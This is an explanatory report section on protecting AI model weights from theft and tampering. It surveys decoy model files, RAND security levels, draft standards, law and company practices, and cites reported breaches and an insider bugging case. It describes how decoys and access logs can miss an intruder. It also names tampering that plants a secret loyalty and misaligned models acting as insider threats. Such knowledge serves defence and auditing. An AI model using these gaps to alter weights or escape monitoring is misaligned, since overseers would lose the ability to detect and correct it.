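A decoy is a fake model file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that employees aren't permitted to use. Any access raises an alert. RAND includes decoys at its third security level but notes that many experts think they don't work.

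NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file that triggers an alert to the security team when someone loads it. The decoy uses Pickle, a Python file format that can run code on loading. An engineer adds code that looks up a unique internet address, and the lookup triggers the alert. This can work even after a thief has copied the file to an outside machine. NVIDIA says that well-placed decoys cause few false alarms, but gives no measured detection rate.

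The decoy can't send an alert if the thief opens it on a machine without a network connection, or reads the numbers without loading the file in the usual way. It also has to be in a format that can run code, such as Pickle, so it would stand out if the developer stored all its real models in the safetensors format, which doesn't run code. Setting the storage log to trigger an alert whenever the decoy is read avoids both problems, although backup programs would set it off unless the developer excluded them.

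Decoys mostly catch people who are searching. Whoever used the engineer's role to overwrite R went straight to the right folder, so a decoy elsewhere would have recorded nothing. A year without decoy alerts is therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with a model. Decoys are more useful for testing the alert system, because the assessor can open one and time the response.

### What security standards require

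A standard may require a developer to protect a model without requiring it to log access, and a developer can log every access without comparing any of them with approved work. An assessor who relies on a standard has to check whether it requires logging and comparison as well as protection.

RAND's levels are the usual starting point, but they cover only theft and copying. RAND says integrity is important but outside the report's scope. The second level requires developers to record all sensitive interactions, including direct access to the weights and changes to code that can reach them, in a "write-but-no-edit system". That level isn't meant to stop insiders, though, so a developer could meet it in full and still be open to the kind of change Osei might make.

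At the third level, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make such copies. Staff also examine a sample of sensitive interactions by hand, and software looks for unusual activity. An auditor could match each logged copy with its approval, but RAND doesn't require the same approval for every write.

The fourth level comes closest to matching logs to authorised work. It requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, for example by sending entries through a one-way connection to a separate network. Every communication must also fit "a small set of well-understood behaviors", and anything else raises an alert. But familiar behaviour isn't necessarily authorised, so a routine-looking fine-tune could pass this test without an authorised-work record. Staff can also add new behaviours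 to the permitted set once they understand them, so the set may become too broad.

RAND cautions that its levels are for rough calibration and aren't a formal standard. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed much more about the higher ones. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights addresses tampering. In it, RAND recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures and keeping a central inventory of production models, but the table has no control for access logs.

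*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from the non-profit SL5 Task Force for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to resist the most capable states. It adds integrity and availability to the goals. It requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one from the group with the strictest vetting. Only tested and signed code may run where it can reach the weights directly, and staff can't use interactive coding environments there. These rules would make matching easier, because every program that accessed the weights would have a signature to look up.

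The draft says little about access logs. It adds to a large NIST catalogue of security controls, but none of its ten groups of controls is the one for audit and accountability. It mentions tamper-evident logging only in connection with checks that chips are running authorised code. This doesn't mean developers could do without access logs, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to adopt most controls from existing high-security standards as well. They treat misaligned AI models as a form of insider threat but leave specific measures against them to later versions.

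NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers to find threats that existing guidance doesn't cover. The draft was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies and is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so an auditor can't yet test a developer against it. According to The National Law Review, NIST urges organisations in another draft to keep inventories of their models, AI agents, access keys and datasets, and to map how data move between systems so they can spot anomalies.

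More detailed standards may follow. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for the third level, the SL5 draft and a security framework for AI data centres. One talk by a RAND researcher was titled "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", which suggests tampering is starting to get the attention that Banerjee and Aarne found lacking.

Of these documents, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines give auditors the most practical instructions. Auditors check the list of models against job logs and confirm that the developer signs its weights and checkpoints, validates them before deployment and documents who approved each promotion. But the guidelines call for independent assessments only once a year, and auditors examine only a sample of models. They test whether the developer has a working process, so the developer still has to compare individual writes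 with approvals every day.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't require them to log each access or match it with an approval, but a developer that promised to do so in its framework could face a penalty for failing.

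The law's reporting duty is narrower. Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The law has other categories of incident, but under this one the developer wouldn't have to report the overwrite of R unless somebody was hurt. A secret loyalty that had influenced customers for a year without injuring anyone might not qualify either.

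Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories with the most capable models should keep a registry of the devices and locations that store unreleased weights. They should control and monitor access to those devices, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged one, and report serious cybersecurity breaches to the authorities. This monitoring could record both of Osei's reads of M, on Tuesday and on Sunday, but the code doesn't require signatories to check whether each read had an approved purpose.

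| Document | Protect models | Log access | Match logs with approvals | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Against theft | From the second level | In part: approval of full copies; alerts on unfamiliar communications | Severe breaches, to law enforcement and others |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Against theft and tampering | Mostly left to other standards | No, but two people authorise sensitive operations | Left to other standards |
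| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Signed and validated files | Yes, for requests to models | In part: list of models against job logs | Audit findings, to those responsible |
| EU code of practice | Mainly against theft | Monitoring of stored weights | No | Serious breaches, to the authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework covering theft and tampering | No specific duty | No specific duty | Tampering that causes death or injury, to the state |

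### What the companies say about their own controls

Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stronger security measures included stricter control of changes and two-person approval for access to model weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to set its security goals. Both statements describe controls or intentions, but neither gives the share of writes that the company can explain or the results of tests with planted changes.

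Contributing to a standard doesn't show that a company meets it. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but add that the people listed don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

In a 2026 Reuters report published by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described broad internal access to information. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about security before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

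OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

This reply addresses weight theft better than it addresses tampering. Someone who can edit training code may be able to change a model without opening its weights. The Reuters report describes who could read the code but doesn't establish who could change it or whether changes needed approval. An assessor would have to ask OpenAI about both.

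Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reported, citing one source, that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

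Outsiders have tested some of these defences uninvited. The security company Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

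Break-ins like these are better evidence than a company's description of its own security, but they test whether someone can get in, not how many altered files an audit would find. A planned outside assessment could measure this if the assessor chose which changes to plant and published how many the audit missed.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept conversations. Officials described it as an effort to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reported that OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on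 30 September. Prosecutors say that surveillance footage showed the engineer near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag.

Lacsina writes in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI said it reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed the employee. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The allegations remain unproven, and the authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved or received any information.

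*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case also shows how investigators can use access records. Prosecutors allege that the accused engineer searched an internal tool for meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts. Each search might have looked harmless on its own. Published accounts credit staff with finding the bugging device and mention no earlier alert about the searches.

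The Reuters report and the criminal charge both concern secrecy, and neither shows that anyone altered a model. To investigate whether anyone did, an assessor would need OpenAI's storage and training logs, its approvals, and hashes of the models it was running at the time.
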